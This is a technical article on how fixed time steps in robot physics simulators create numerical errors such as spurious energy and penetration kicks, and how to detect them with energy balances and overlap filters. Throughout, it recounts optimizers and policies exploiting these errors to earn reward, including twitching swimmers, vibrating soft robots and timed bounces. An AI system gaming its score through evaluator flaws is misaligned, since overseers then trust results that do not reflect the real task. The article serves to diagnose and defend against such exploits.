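# Time-step errors in simulated physics: how optimizers exploit them and how to check for them

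## How a simulator advances time

A physics simulator is a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Engineers train and test robot controllers in simulators because a simulated fall damages no hardware and one computer can run thousands of robots at once. The laws of motion hold at every instant, but the program computes the motion only at separate moments, and each jump from one moment to the next introduces a small error. The error usually doesn't matter, but an optimizer, a program that searches for the behavior with the highest score, may settle on a behavior that succeeds only because of it. Such a behavior is a discretization exploit. For example, a simulated robot may do what a real robot cannot, such as passing its foot through a thin obstacle between two moments or drawing energy from a contact that should only absorb it.

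### State, step and integrator

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the forces applied from outside, determines how it will move next. For a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, the state is the position $x$, measured from the rest point, and the velocity $v$. A differential equation gives the rate at which the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = -\omega^2 x, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{k/m}.$$

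The exact solution for the mass's motion is a cosine with angular frequency $\omega$. A walking robot's motion has no such formula, so the simulator uses the state at time $t$ to compute an approximate state at time $t + h$, then repeats. The interval $h$ is the physics step, and the rule that computes the new state is the integrator.

Three integrators differ only in which values they put on the right-hand side. Explicit Euler uses old values throughout:

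$$v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n.$$

Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then moves the mass with the new velocity:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_{n+1}.$$

Implicit Euler also evaluates the spring force at the new position, which the program does not yet know:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_{n+1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_{n+1}.$$

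Substituting the second equation into the first gives $v_{n+1} = (v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)/(1 + h^2\omega^2)$. This takes a single division for one spring, but a robot requires a system of equations at every step, which simulators usually solve only approximately.

Take a mass of 1 kg on a spring of 100 N/m, so that $\omega$ is 10 radians per second. Release it from rest at 100 mm and advance it by one step of 10 ms:

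| Rule | Position (mm) | Velocity (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 99.50 | −99.83 |
| Explicit Euler | 100.00 | −100.00 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 99.00 | −100.00 |
| Implicit Euler | 99.01 | −99.01 |

All three miss the position by about half a millimeter, explicit Euler on one side and the other two on the opposite side.

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used robotics simulator, describes semi-implicit Euler as the standard choice in physics simulation. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler because the semi-implicit rule requires the same amount of computation and is, according to the manual, strictly better. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes the same order of steps in another robotics simulator: compute accelerations, update velocities, correct the velocities for contacts and other constraints, and then move the bodies.

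### Order, consistency and two kinds of error

Halving the step in the example to 5 ms cuts explicit Euler's error after one step to a quarter, from 0.5 mm to 0.125 mm. The simulator then needs twice as many steps to cover the same time, so the accumulated error falls by about half. An integrator has order $p$ if its accumulated error shrinks in proportion to $h^p$. All three Euler rules have order one, so a user cannot tell from the order which of them adds energy to the spring and which removes it.

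The standard bound for explicit Euler, which *Trajectory Replay* (2026) restates in a paper on generative models, shows how the errors pile up. Each step adds a new error of at most $Mh^2/2$, where $M$ bounds the second derivative of the state. Each step also multiplies the error already present by at most $1 + hL$, where $L$ measures how sharply the rate of change depends on the state. Summing over all steps up to time $t$ gives

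$$E(t) \le \frac{Mh}{2L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

For fixed $t$, the bound goes to zero with $h$, but the constant can be enormous. A 1 kg mass resting on a contact spring of 100,000 N/m has $\omega \approx 316$ radians per second. In suitably scaled units, $L$ equals $\omega$, and the factor $e^{Lt}$ passes ten trillion within a tenth of a second. The bound overstates the error for an oscillator, and it is too loose to show that a simulation of a robot standing on the ground is accurate.

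Some simulators also offer higher-order methods, such as MuJoCo's fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within a step. For smooth motion, halving the step cuts this method's error about sixteenfold. Contact can change forces abruptly within a step, and shortening the step then reduces the error less.

An integrator is consistent with a model if its computed motion approaches the exact solution as $h$ goes to zero. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025), which presents a new integrator for robots in contact, builds on this property and distinguishes two errors that users often treat as one. Numerical error is the difference between the computed motion and the exact solution of the model's equations, while modeling error is the difference between those equations and the real machine. A wrong friction coefficient is a modeling error, so changing the step size won't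 fix it. The half-millimeter error in the table is purely numerical.

The two are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. In several simulators that solve contact by convex optimization, including MuJoCo, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface at a height proportional to its speed. Kurtz and Castro point out that for soft contacts this gap does not close as the step shrinks, so rerunning the simulation with smaller steps will not remove it. The MuJoCo manual acknowledges a related effect, that an object can start to slip only by moving slightly away from the surface, and says this makes soft materials more realistic.

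The model itself can also depend on the time step. By default, MuJoCo's newest integrator, added in September 2026, replaces any contact spring too stiff for the current step with the stiffest one that will not rebound. Reducing $h$ then changes the equations as well as the accuracy of their solution.

### Two clocks

A robot's controller rarely makes a decision at every physics step. The interval between two decisions is the control period, $T$, and it usually spans several physics steps. Between decisions the simulator keeps the controller's last output constant, an arrangement that control engineers call a zero-order hold:

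$$u(t) = u_k \quad \text{for} \quad kT \le t < (k+1)T.$$

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk over rough ground. Their policy, the neural network that chooses the robot's actions, made 50 decisions per second, so the control period $T$ was 20 ms. The physics step was 5 ms, so there were four steps per decision. The policy set target angles for the joints, which stayed fixed during each control period. A second network, standing in for the motors, converted those targets into torques at every physics step, so the torques could change four times per control period.

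Rudin and colleagues wanted the longest usable time step, since every extra step takes computing time, and they chose 5 ms. (Their appendix says they could not use a "smaller" step, but the argument requires "larger".) The physics engine could have used a longer step, but the motor network became unstable. A user who sees that a simulation runs stably at some step therefore learns which component fails first, but little about how accurate the contacts are.

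Five years later, *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) still uses the same timing. It simulates a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, with a 5 ms time step and holds each velocity command for four time steps. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), which studies robots driven by artificial muscles, the simulator ran at 500 Hz to stay numerically stable, and the policy ran at 100 Hz because learning went better at the slower rate.

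The number of physics steps per decision, which robotics papers often call the decimation, affects what a policy can learn. In a walking task reported in *GS-Playground* (2026), the simulator IsaacLab ran faster with one physics step per decision than with four, but its policy never reached a competitive reward with one. The GS-Playground engine reached a comparable reward with a single step. *GS-Playground* presents this as a sign that the engine stays faithful at longer steps, but the evidence is weak because the reward is measured inside the simulator, where a policy can earn it from numerical error as well as from good walking.

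MuJoCo computes accelerations from the state and control at time $t$ and then advances to $t + h$, so a controller that reads contact forces just before the next step gets values one step old.

### Contact in outline

When two bodies touch, forces change within a few milliseconds, and simulators handle this in two broad ways.

Penalty contact lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a spring-like force. If $\phi$ is the distance between the surfaces, negative when they overlap, the simplest version is $f = k\max(0, -\phi)$, usually with some damping. Stiff springs require small time steps. Semi-implicit Euler is stable on an undamped spring only if the time step $h$ is below $2/\omega$. For a 1 kg body on a contact spring of 100,000 N/m, that limit is 6.3 ms. At the stiffness Kurtz and Castro give for steel, about 10 million N/m, it is 0.63 ms.

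A step below the limit can still make the contact inaccurate. Suppose the 1 kg body hits the softer of those two springs at 1 m/s. In the exact motion, it sinks 3.2 mm and leaves after about 10 ms. With a physics step of 5 ms, the whole bounce lasts about two steps, and the first step that detects an overlap may find the body nearly 5 mm deep, well past the exact maximum. The spring force would then be close to 500 N, compared with an exact peak of 316 N. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) demonstrates time-discretization errors of this kind in a toy penalty model, where smaller steps reduce them, and also finds them in MuJoCo.

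The second family uses a constraint solver. Instead of following the contact force through time, the solver computes one impulse for each contact in each step, that is, the force added up over the whole interval:

$$\gamma = \int_{t}^{t+h} f(s)\, ds.$$

An impulse-based method chooses the impulses so that the velocities at the end of the step satisfy the contact constraints and the law of friction. It can handle perfectly rigid bodies, whose velocities may jump, and it tolerates longer steps than a stiff spring does. However, it computes only one impulse per direction for each step, so if a foot lands, skids and lifts off within a 5 ms step, the sequence of events is lost. With rigid bodies and friction, the exact problem is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly, so many solvers compute an approximate answer. MuJoCo uses this approach but softens the constraints,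 which makes the problem convex and solvable by standard methods. Some packages include both approaches. *Time integration in Chrono::Engine* (Tasora, 2017) describes one group of integrators for non-smooth contact and another for ordinary differential equations.

A simulator must detect which bodies are touching, and checking their geometry takes a lot of computation. Fixed-step simulators typically check once per step. A body moving at 5 m/s travels 25 mm in a 5 ms step, and the simulator doesn't check the positions in between unless it adds a special test.

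### Why a search finds the errors

An engineer who writes a controller by hand and runs it in simulation will usually meet errors that push in no particular direction. An optimizer compares a great many behaviors and keeps the ones that score best. Write the score in simulation as the score under exact motion plus an error:

$$J_h(\pi) = J(\pi) + e_h(\pi).$$

Choosing the behavior $\pi$ with the highest $J_h$ favors a high error $e_h$ as much as a high $J$. If a million behaviors are equally good under exact motion and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the chosen behavior's error will be, on average, nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

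The same state and input produce the same time-step error every time, so a policy that happens upon an error that increases its reward can learn to return to the state that causes it. At 200 steps per second, a gain of half a millimeter per step adds up to 10 cm/s of motion that requires no effort. Training also gives the policy many chances to find such errors. The run by Rudin and colleagues used 1,500 updates of 98,304 decisions each. That comes to roughly 590 million physics steps, or 34 days of simulated walking, in under 20 minutes on one workstation.

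People who evolved virtual creatures to swim or walk in the 1990s warned that evolution would exploit any energy leak in the simulator, and even round-off error. A search that rewards speed exposes bugs in a physics engine thoroughly, though slowly.

A policy can have an odd gait without exploiting the simulator. Rudin and colleagues, who used a 5 ms time step, saw policies that dragged a leg or held the body too high, and they corrected both by adjusting the reward. Their final policy climbed stairs on the physical robot, so a 5 ms step does not by itself make a result false.

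### Fixed steps and error targets

Unlike robotics simulators, simulation tools in mechanical engineering shorten the step whenever the error grows. Programs such as Adams and RecurDyn let the user set an error target, then automatically adjust the step to meet it. Engineers use these programs to design vehicles and machinery, and they need predictions they can defend in a certification process. They combine the adjustable step with contact models supported by decades of laboratory measurements.

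Robotics took its simulation methods largely from computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. According to Kurtz and Castro, fixed steps persisted mainly because stiff contact and sharp friction force conventional error-controlled integrators to take tiny steps, and sometimes stall them altogether. Fixed steps also make computing time predictable. Someone steering a simulated arm by hand needs each update on time, and a program that trains thousands of robots together benefits from advancing them all at the same pace. Kurtz and Castro argue that their own integrator removes much of the conflict between error control and speed. Their speed tests support this on the scenes they chose, but they ran one scene at a time, and some of the rival simulators are built to run many in parallel.

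With a fixed step, the user chooses $h$ before knowing what the policy will do, and the simulator uses the same $h$ for a gentle stance and a hard landing. It gives no warning when the error becomes large, so anyone evaluating the behavior has to look for physical signs of the error. The most direct sign is energy that no motor supplied.

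## Finding energy that the time step creates

A simulated machine, like a real one, should gain mechanical energy only when something does work on it. Let $E$ be the kinetic energy of all the bodies plus the energy stored in springs and in height. Over any interval, compare the change in $E$ with the work $W$ of the motors and the losses $D$ to friction, drag and damping:

$$E_{\text{created}} = \Delta E - W + D.$$

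Under the exact equations of motion, the result is zero. Simulators rarely output $D$, but losses cannot be negative, so if $E$ rises by more than $W$, the simulation has created energy. A simulation can also create energy while $E$ falls, if the losses are large enough.

A constant force $F$ acting on a single mass for one step changes its kinetic energy by exactly $Fh$ times the average of the old and new velocities. Calculating motor work from only one of those velocities introduces an error about as large as the one the check is meant to find. Penalty contacts also store energy while bodies overlap, so comparing two moments when nothing touches keeps that energy out of the comparison.

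### Explicit Euler on a spring

The energy of a mass on a spring is proportional to $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$. Inserting the explicit Euler rule gives

$$(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2 = \left(1 + (h\omega)^2\right)\left(v_n^2 + \omega^2 x_n^2\right),$$

because the two cross terms cancel. Every step multiplies the energy by $1 + (h\omega)^2$, whatever the position or velocity. Over a time $t$ the growth is roughly $e^{h\omega^2 t}$, so the exponent rises with the square of the frequency.

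With a time step of 1/150 s, a motion at 30 radians per second (about five cycles a second) gains 4% in energy per step, which compounds to about 360-fold in one second. A motion at 3 radians per second gains 6% over the same second. Halving the step reduces the fast motion's growth to about 20-fold, which is still far too large.

Damping in the model can hide the energy gain in slow motions. If $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, meaning the damping as a fraction of the smallest amount that stops the mass from oscillating, then the factor per step becomes $1 - 2\zeta h\omega + (h\omega)^2$. Energy grows only if $\zeta < h\omega/2$. In the example, a damping ratio just above 0.01 keeps the slow motion from growing, but the fast one needs more than 0.1. A simulator can therefore seem accurate in ordinary movements and still add energy to anything that oscillates quickly.

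### Sims's swimmers

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into this error in the early 1990s when he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), which Sims co-wrote, includes the story among dozens from people who run evolutionary searches. His simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Evolution then produced creatures that twitched small body parts very fast and swam at unrealistic speeds, using what the collection calls "free energy".

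The growth formula explains why the twitching parts were small and the motion quick. In Sims's system, a muscle's maximum strength grew with the cross section of the parts it joined, while mass grew with volume, so small parts could swing faster than large ones. Lehman and colleagues don't give the step size of the Euler version, so nobody can compute how much energy those swimmers gained. They also don't explain how twitching moved the swimmers forward, though a part that moves too fast will push too hard against simulated water.

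Sims's 1994 system used an adaptive Runge–Kutta method, which estimated its error and typically took one to five steps per 1/30 s frame. The shortest of those steps is the 1/150 s used in the example above. With that step, a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method would lose about 0.01% of the fast oscillation's energy in a second, whereas explicit Euler would multiply that energy by 360.

Later researchers still had this problem after changing the integrator. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine, generally with a step of 0.05 s. Some creatures evolved movements whose forces and velocities were too great for the engine at that step, and errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings, checked for high velocities,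 and aborted the simulation of any creature that failed either check. These checks catch explosions but would miss a swimmer that goes 20% too fast.

### A bounce that depends on timing

Semi-implicit Euler does not have this steady growth. On a spring of stiffness $k$, the energy changes in one step by

$$E_{n+1} - E_n = \frac{kh}{2}\left(x_{n+1}v_{n+1} - x_n v_n\right),$$

so the quantity $E - \tfrac{1}{2}khxv$ stays exactly constant. The energy itself wobbles during each swing, by a fraction of roughly $h\omega/2$, and keeps coming back. With $h\omega = 0.2$ a plot of energy may swing by 10% either way without any lasting gain.

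A wall breaks this pattern because its spring only pushes. The spring switches on at the first sample where the body overlaps the wall and off at the first sample where it no longer does, and the body leaves with whatever part of the wobble remains at that moment.

Suppose a 1 kg mass meets a spring wall of 19,600 N/m at 1 m/s, with no damping and a 10 ms step. Here $\omega$ is 140 radians per second and $h\omega$ is 1.4, below the stability limit of 2. In the exact motion the mass sinks 7.1 mm and leaves after 22 ms at 1 m/s. In the simulation, the first overlapping sample can lie at any depth $d$ up to 10 mm, because the mass travels 10 mm per step. With $d$ in meters and inward motion positive, the next two steps give

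$$v_1 = 1 - 196d, \qquad x_1 = 0.01 - 0.96d,$$
$$v_2 = -(0.96 + 7.84d), \qquad x_2 = 0.0004 - 1.0384d.$$

If $d$ exceeds 0.385 mm, $x_2$ is negative, so the contact is over and the mass leaves at $0.96 + 7.84d$. If the first sample is shallower, the wall pushes once more and the mass leaves at about $1.038 - 196d$. Exit speeds range from 0.963 to 1.038 m/s.

| Depth of first overlapping sample (mm) | Exit speed (m/s) | Change in energy |
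|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.963 | −7.2% |
| 2 | 0.976 | −4.8% |
| 5 | 0.999 | −0.2% |
| 8 | 1.023 | +4.6% |
| 10 | 1.038 | +7.8% |

If all depths are equally likely, the average change is a gain of about 0.2%. An engineer who drops a ball a hundred times from random heights will see scatter and hardly any drift, and may reasonably call the contact accurate.

A controller can beat the average by timing its arrival. At 1 m/s, arriving 5 ms earlier or later moves the first overlapping sample by 5 mm. On a 1 m approach, that takes a speed change of half a percent, or about 1% of the kinetic energy, and it can turn a bounce that conserves energy into one that gains 7.8%. The equations are linear, so the same percentages apply at any speed if the depth is measured as a fraction of the distance covered in one step. Ten bounces at the best phase would raise the speed by 46% and more than double the energy.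 A policy can find that phase from the sampled positions alone.

Shrinking the step does remove the gain eventually, but not steadily. Let $s$ be the depth of the first overlapping sample as a fraction of the distance moved per step, and $s'$ the same fraction for the first sample outside the wall. The constant quantity above then gives

$$\frac{E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}}} = \frac{1 - (h\omega)^2 s(1-s)}{1 - (h\omega)^2 s'(1-s')} \le \frac{1}{1 - (h\omega)^2/4}.$$

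At 1 ms, the bound limits the gain to 0.5% per bounce. At 5 ms, the exit speed ranges from 0.940 to 1.064 m/s, and the best bounce gains 13%, more than at 10 ms. The gain is smaller at 10 ms because the contact lasts almost exactly two steps, so the errors at entry and exit nearly cancel. Someone who halved the step once, from 10 ms to 5 ms, and saw the gain grow might wrongly conclude that the time step didn't cause it.

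### The virtual wall in haptics

Engineers of haptic devices, motorized handles that let a person feel virtual objects, have a formula for a closely related problem. The device reads the handle's position once per control period $T$ and applies the force of a virtual wall of stiffness $K$ through a zero-order hold. The position behind the force is between 0 and $T$ old, so on average the force lags by $T/2$:

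$$-K\,x\!\left(t - \tfrac{T}{2}\right) \approx -Kx + \frac{KT}{2}\,v.$$

The extra term pushes in the direction of motion, so it acts as a damper with coefficient $-KT/2$. Friction in the handle has to cancel it.

Colgate and Schenkel made this exact in 1997. If $b$ is the physical damping of the device and $B$ the damping that the program adds to the virtual wall, the condition is

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|.$$

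When the condition holds, the device is passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than the person has put in. Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, found a step in the original derivation that lacked a proper justification, proved it, and arrived at the same bound. The condition is necessary and sufficient when the device simulates a spring that pulls as well as pushes, and still sufficient when it simulates a wall that only pushes. The analysis ignores sensor noise and the dynamics of the amplifier.

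Damping in software makes the requirement stricter. The program estimates velocity from the last two positions, and if the handle reverses direction at every sample, the held damping force adds energy to the motion. Tustin's method, a different discretization, changes the $+B$ to $-B$ in theory, but Roberts and colleagues show that a computing delay of any fraction of a period then makes the system non-passive. Even without virtual damping, a delay of one full period triples the bound to $3KT/2$.

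For the wall of 19,600 N/m at 10 ms, with no virtual damping, the device needs more than 98 N·s/m of physical damping. With that much damping, a 1 kg handle moving freely at 1 m/s would coast to a stop within about 10 mm. The required damping falls to 9.8 N·s/m at 1 ms, and rises to 294 N·s/m at 10 ms with a one-period delay.

In a haptic device the extra energy is real, because the motor supplies it. A simulated robot whose controller imitates a spring by updating its force once per control period has the same lag, and so would the real robot, so that energy should be counted in $W$. When the simulator's own contact force is late, no motor supplies the extra energy, and the haptic condition is a conservative guide, not an exact limit. Semi-implicit Euler compensates for the lag by moving each body with its new velocity, which is why the bounce above gained almost no energy on average.

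### Penetration correction

An impulse-based solver can stop two bodies from approaching each other and still leave them overlapping, so the simulator has to push them apart. The common rule, called Baumgarte stabilization, demands a separation speed proportional to the depth $d$:

$$v_{\text{corr}} = \frac{\beta d}{h}.$$

The contact correction removes a fraction $\beta$ of the overlap per step. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a step of 10 ms, an overlap of 1 cm produces a separation speed of 0.2 m/s.

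This speed is an ordinary velocity, so the body keeps it. If the overlap is with a side wall, the body drifts away at 0.2 m/s once it is free. On the ground, gravity reduces the speed by about 0.1 m/s per step, so the body doesn't hop, but it ends up 1 cm higher. For a 1 kg body, that adds 0.1 J of potential energy that no motor supplied.

The share of the correction energy that is new depends on what caused the overlap. A body that runs into a wall at speed $v$ is at most $vh$ deep at the first overlapping sample, so its correction speed is at most $\beta v$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a collision that should absorb all the motion returns up to a fifth of the speed and 4% of the energy. This limit does not depend on the step size $h$, so smaller steps do not lower it. If the overlap has another cause, such as a bad starting pose or a mistake in collision detection, all of the correction energy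 is new.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, describes a task with a can and a basket in which the can sometimes flew off because PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, detected a false collision. Across 99 such events, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm between can and basket. In the 35 episodes that the audit traced, the parts reported as overlapping were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began, and the can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so the two had never touched. PhysX removed the false overlap within one step, which changed the can's velocity by 4.36 m/s, enough to throw it almost a meter high. Removing 21.5 mm in a single step implies a speed of 5.4 m/s, which corresponds to a step of about 4 ms.

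According to the audit, the engine caused the false contacts, rather than the policy. PhysX reproduced all 20 of the false contacts tested when it was given the recorded poses outside the benchmark. These contacts were accidents, but a policy rewarded for moving the can far could presumably learn to reach such a pose.

Other engines push overlapping objects apart less forcefully by default. From a 20 mm overlap, Bullet expelled the can at 1.02 m/s and MuJoCo at 1.05 m/s. The Baumgarte formula gives 1.0 m/s for that depth with $\beta = 0.2$ and a 4 ms step. Raising Bullet's error correction to 0.8 in the audit increased the can's exit speed to 10.22 m/s, whereas the formula gives 4 m/s, so the formula is at best a rough guide for aggressive settings.

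### Limiting the kick

One remedy, split impulses, keeps the correction out of the velocity. The solver computes a second set of velocities, uses them only to separate the bodies, and discards them at the end of the step. This removes the side-wall drift, but the free lift remains because the body still ends up higher. The correction may also move the body into a neighbor on the other side, and the extra solve takes more computing time.

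A simpler option is to limit the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* reports that this limit helped, while changing the can's mass or the number of solver iterations did not. With a limit of 1 m/s, the median distance the can traveled fell to 10 cm, and at 0.1 m/s the can was not thrown from any pose. However, a lower limit makes deep overlaps last longer. At 0.1 m/s, a 21.5 mm overlap takes about a fifth of a second to clear, during which a gripper may be holding an object from the inside.

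The cap is easy to set too high. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated humanoids to handle objects, lists a maximum separation velocity of 100 and a physics step of 1/60 s. If the engine clears an overlap in one step, a cap of 100 m/s has no effect unless the overlap is more than 1.6 m deep. *InterPrior* instead reduces overlap, particularly for thin objects, by adding a small offset around objects. This enlarges the collision boundary slightly but avoids the extra computation of a more accurate solver.

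Contact damping removes created energy along with energy that the body ought to keep. In the bounce above, a contact that always lost more than 8% of the energy could never show a net gain, but the loss would still depend on the timing, and a controller could still choose the moment that lost the least. Heavy damping can also make the simulation unstable. If the damping force is computed from the old velocity, a damper of 98 N·s/m removes 98% of a 1 kg body's speed in one 10 ms step, and a damper twice as strong would send the body back at nearly the same speed.

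*SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from camera recordings, removes overlaps in the starting pose. It lets the engine push overlapping objects apart while setting every velocity to zero after each step, then stores the settled poses for later runs. Zeroing the velocities keeps the objects from flying apart, but it also prevents them from moving normally, so the method can't be used once the robot starts work.

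### Soft robots that vibrated across the ground

The best-documented case of a search exploiting penetration correction involves soft robots made of small cells, some of which swell and shrink like muscle. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved these robots in a simulator called VoxCAD. Each robot could fill a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of cells, and its score was the distance its center of mass moved over ten muscle cycles. Each run evolved 30 robots at a time for 1,000 generations.

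Lehman and colleagues tell what went wrong. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how coarse a time step each body could tolerate. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them smaller steps, so a body with few cells got a large one. The exploit then worked as follows:

1. Evolution pared the robots down to a few cells, and the time step grew.
2. The bottom cells sank into the ground between two steps, before the simulator detected a collision.
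3. The simulator applied an upward force to correct the overlap.
4. The robot rose, fell back into the ground and received another push. It vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor.

Even small pushes supply useful power. A 1 kg robot that the ground lifts by 5 mm ten times a second receives about half a watt. Lehman and colleagues do not explain the sideways motion, though an uneven body that pushes off at a slant could produce it.

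The step-size rule also failed to distinguish stability from accurate ground contact. At a large step, a body with few cells may be stable, meaning that the oscillations of its internal springs do not grow without limit, even while its lowest cells are well inside the ground.

The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the step calculation so that bodies sank less into the ground. Only the adjusted calculation addresses the cause. More damping absorbs the push after it has happened, and a larger minimum size only keeps the search away from the largest steps. The account gives no speeds from before and after the changes, so the effect of each is unknown.

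The 2013 paper does not mention the exploit, so the source is the later collection, which is a good one because all four of the paper's authors also signed it. The paper's Jitter gait may be an example of the exploit, since it appeared only in runs that penalized robots for their cells or for the connections between them. But Cheney and colleagues describe the Jitter as a long body bouncing its rear section up and down, which muscle cells can do without energy from numerical error. They archived the evolved robots, the code and the settings, so a rerun at a small fixed time step could show whether the gait depends on the exploit.

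### Training policies to avoid overlap

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI for machines that act in the physical world, lists interpenetration and spurious impulses among the errors that a learned policy can exploit. It adds that the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and constraint softness determine which of these errors an optimizer can find. It gives this as a general warning, without a measured case.

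Many well-known examples have causes other than the time step. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, describes the 2020 hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which agents repeatedly found bugs in a MuJoCo environment. In the most famous trick, the seekers climbed onto boxes and surfed over the hiders' walls. The cause was a fault in the model's rules, which let agents propel themselves whether or not they touched the floor, so surfing would work just as well with an infinitely small time step.

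Training itself can also address interpenetration. *IndustReal* (2023), an early example, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert pegs into holes. The clearances were so tight that a slight overlap between the parts could look like success. After each episode, a separate program measured the maximum depth of overlap. If it exceeded 1 mm, training ignored the episode's reward. Otherwise, in the best-performing version, training weighted the reward by depth.

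*IndustReal* compared filtering out the bad episodes and weighting the rest with filtering alone and with ignoring overlap, running 1,000 simulated trials for each of five random seeds. Filtering and weighting together were best at both avoiding overlap and learning the task. This suggests that insertions without overlap are no harder to learn than those that rely on it, although both results were measured in the simulator.

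*DeVI* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to handle objects, explains why overlap persists in current work. The solver runs a fixed number of iterations per step, and a hand gripping an object makes many contacts at once, so the solver stops before it has resolved them all. *DeVI* also points out that the shapes on screen are often more detailed than the shapes used for collisions. Fingers that appear to sink into a cup in a video may therefore not be touching it in the simulation.

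To limit overlap, *DeVI* follows earlier work in penalizing the power used by the hand's joints. A gentler grip should push less deeply into the object. But the penalty applies only to motor power, not to energy added by the contact solver. If the policy can get a push from that energy, the penalty could make it more likely to do so.

A depth limit can also miss energy that the solver adds. A solver that clears a 1 mm overlap in one 5 ms step pushes the parts apart at 0.2 m/s, and an episode with many such pushes would still pass *IndustReal*'s filter. Anyone evaluating a contact-heavy policy should record the energy balance as well as the depth.

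## Finding instability that the integrator hides

Explicit Euler adds energy to an oscillation, which is easy to notice when the simulation blows up. Implicit Euler removes energy at every step, so a controller that would make a real robot shake harder and harder can look stable in simulation. In the energy balance, $E_{\text{created}}$ is then negative, which is easy to mistake for friction.

### The test equation

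Near a resting state, small motions of a robot and its controller approximately obey linear equations. Their solutions are sums of independent patterns of motion, which engineers call modes. The amplitude $x$ of each mode follows the test equation

$$\dot{x} = \lambda x, \qquad \lambda = \sigma \pm i\omega,$$

where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the linear equations. The real part $\sigma$ is the growth rate, so the amplitude changes by a factor $e^{\sigma t}$, and $\omega$ is the angular frequency. A motion that doesn't oscillate, such as a pole toppling over, has a real $\lambda$.

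For this equation, the implicit Euler step is $x_{n+1} = x_n + h\lambda x_{n+1}$, which gives

$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{1 - h\lambda}.$$

The simulated mode decays if this multiplier has a magnitude below 1. An integrator is A-stable if every mode that decays in the exact solution also decays in the simulation, at any step size. It is L-stable if it is A-stable and the multiplier goes to zero as $\lambda$ goes to $-\infty$, so that very fast decay in the model stays fast in the simulation. Implicit Euler has both properties.

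Simulators use implicit integrators because contact is stiff. Suppose a 1 kg body moves against a damper of 10,000 N·s/m, so that $\lambda$ is −10,000 per second. With a step of 2 ms, explicit Euler multiplies the velocity by −19 per step, and it is stable only with steps below 0.2 ms. Implicit Euler multiplies the velocity by 1/21 per 2 ms step. The exact factor is close to zero, so implicit Euler is inaccurate here, but it still correctly brings the body to rest.

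### Growth that looks like decay

A-stability only concerns modes that should decay. For a growing oscillation, the squared magnitude of implicit Euler's denominator is

$$|1 - h\lambda|^2 = (1 - h\sigma)^2 + h^2\omega^2.$$

The simulated oscillation shrinks whenever this exceeds 1. Expanding the square and rearranging gives the condition for hidden growth:

$$\sigma < \frac{h(\sigma^2 + \omega^2)}{2}.$$

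For an oscillation at 10 Hz, $\omega$ is 62.8 radians per second. With a step of 2 ms, the condition holds for growth rates up to about 4 per second, so an oscillation that grows by almost half each cycle can look steady. At a growth rate of 3 per second, the exact amplitude grows 20-fold in one second, while the simulated amplitude falls to 38% of its starting value.

The largest growth rate that implicit Euler conceals rises roughly with the square of the frequency:

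| Frequency | $h$ = 1 ms | $h$ = 2 ms | $h$ = 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.02 per second | 0.04 per second | 0.1 per second |
| 10 Hz | 2 per second | 4 per second | 10 per second |
| 30 Hz | 18 per second | 37 per second | 133 per second |

Once $h\omega$ exceeds 1, the simulated oscillation shrinks no matter how fast the real one grows. This threshold is 80 Hz for a 2 ms step and 32 Hz for a 5 ms step.

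When $h\omega$ and $h\sigma$ are small, the simulated growth rate is about $\sigma - h\omega^2/2$, so implicit Euler acts on a spring of stiffness $k$ like an extra damper with coefficient $hk$. In the haptic wall, sampling the position acted like a damper with negative coefficient, $-KT/2$. A simulator that treats a robot's position servo implicitly therefore adds damping, while a real servo loses some because it samples its sensor. A high servo gain that looks stable in such a simulation may still make the real joint vibrate.

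A fall has a real, positive $\lambda$, so the multiplier $1/(1 - h\lambda)$ has a magnitude below 1 only if $h\lambda$ exceeds 2. A 1 m pendulum balanced upside down falls with $\lambda \approx 3.1$ per second, so hiding its fall would take a step of more than 0.6 s. With a 2 ms step, implicit Euler makes the pendulum fall about 0.3% too fast. If a simulated robot stays upright, the integrator is therefore probably not hiding a slow topple, though it may be hiding a fast tremor.

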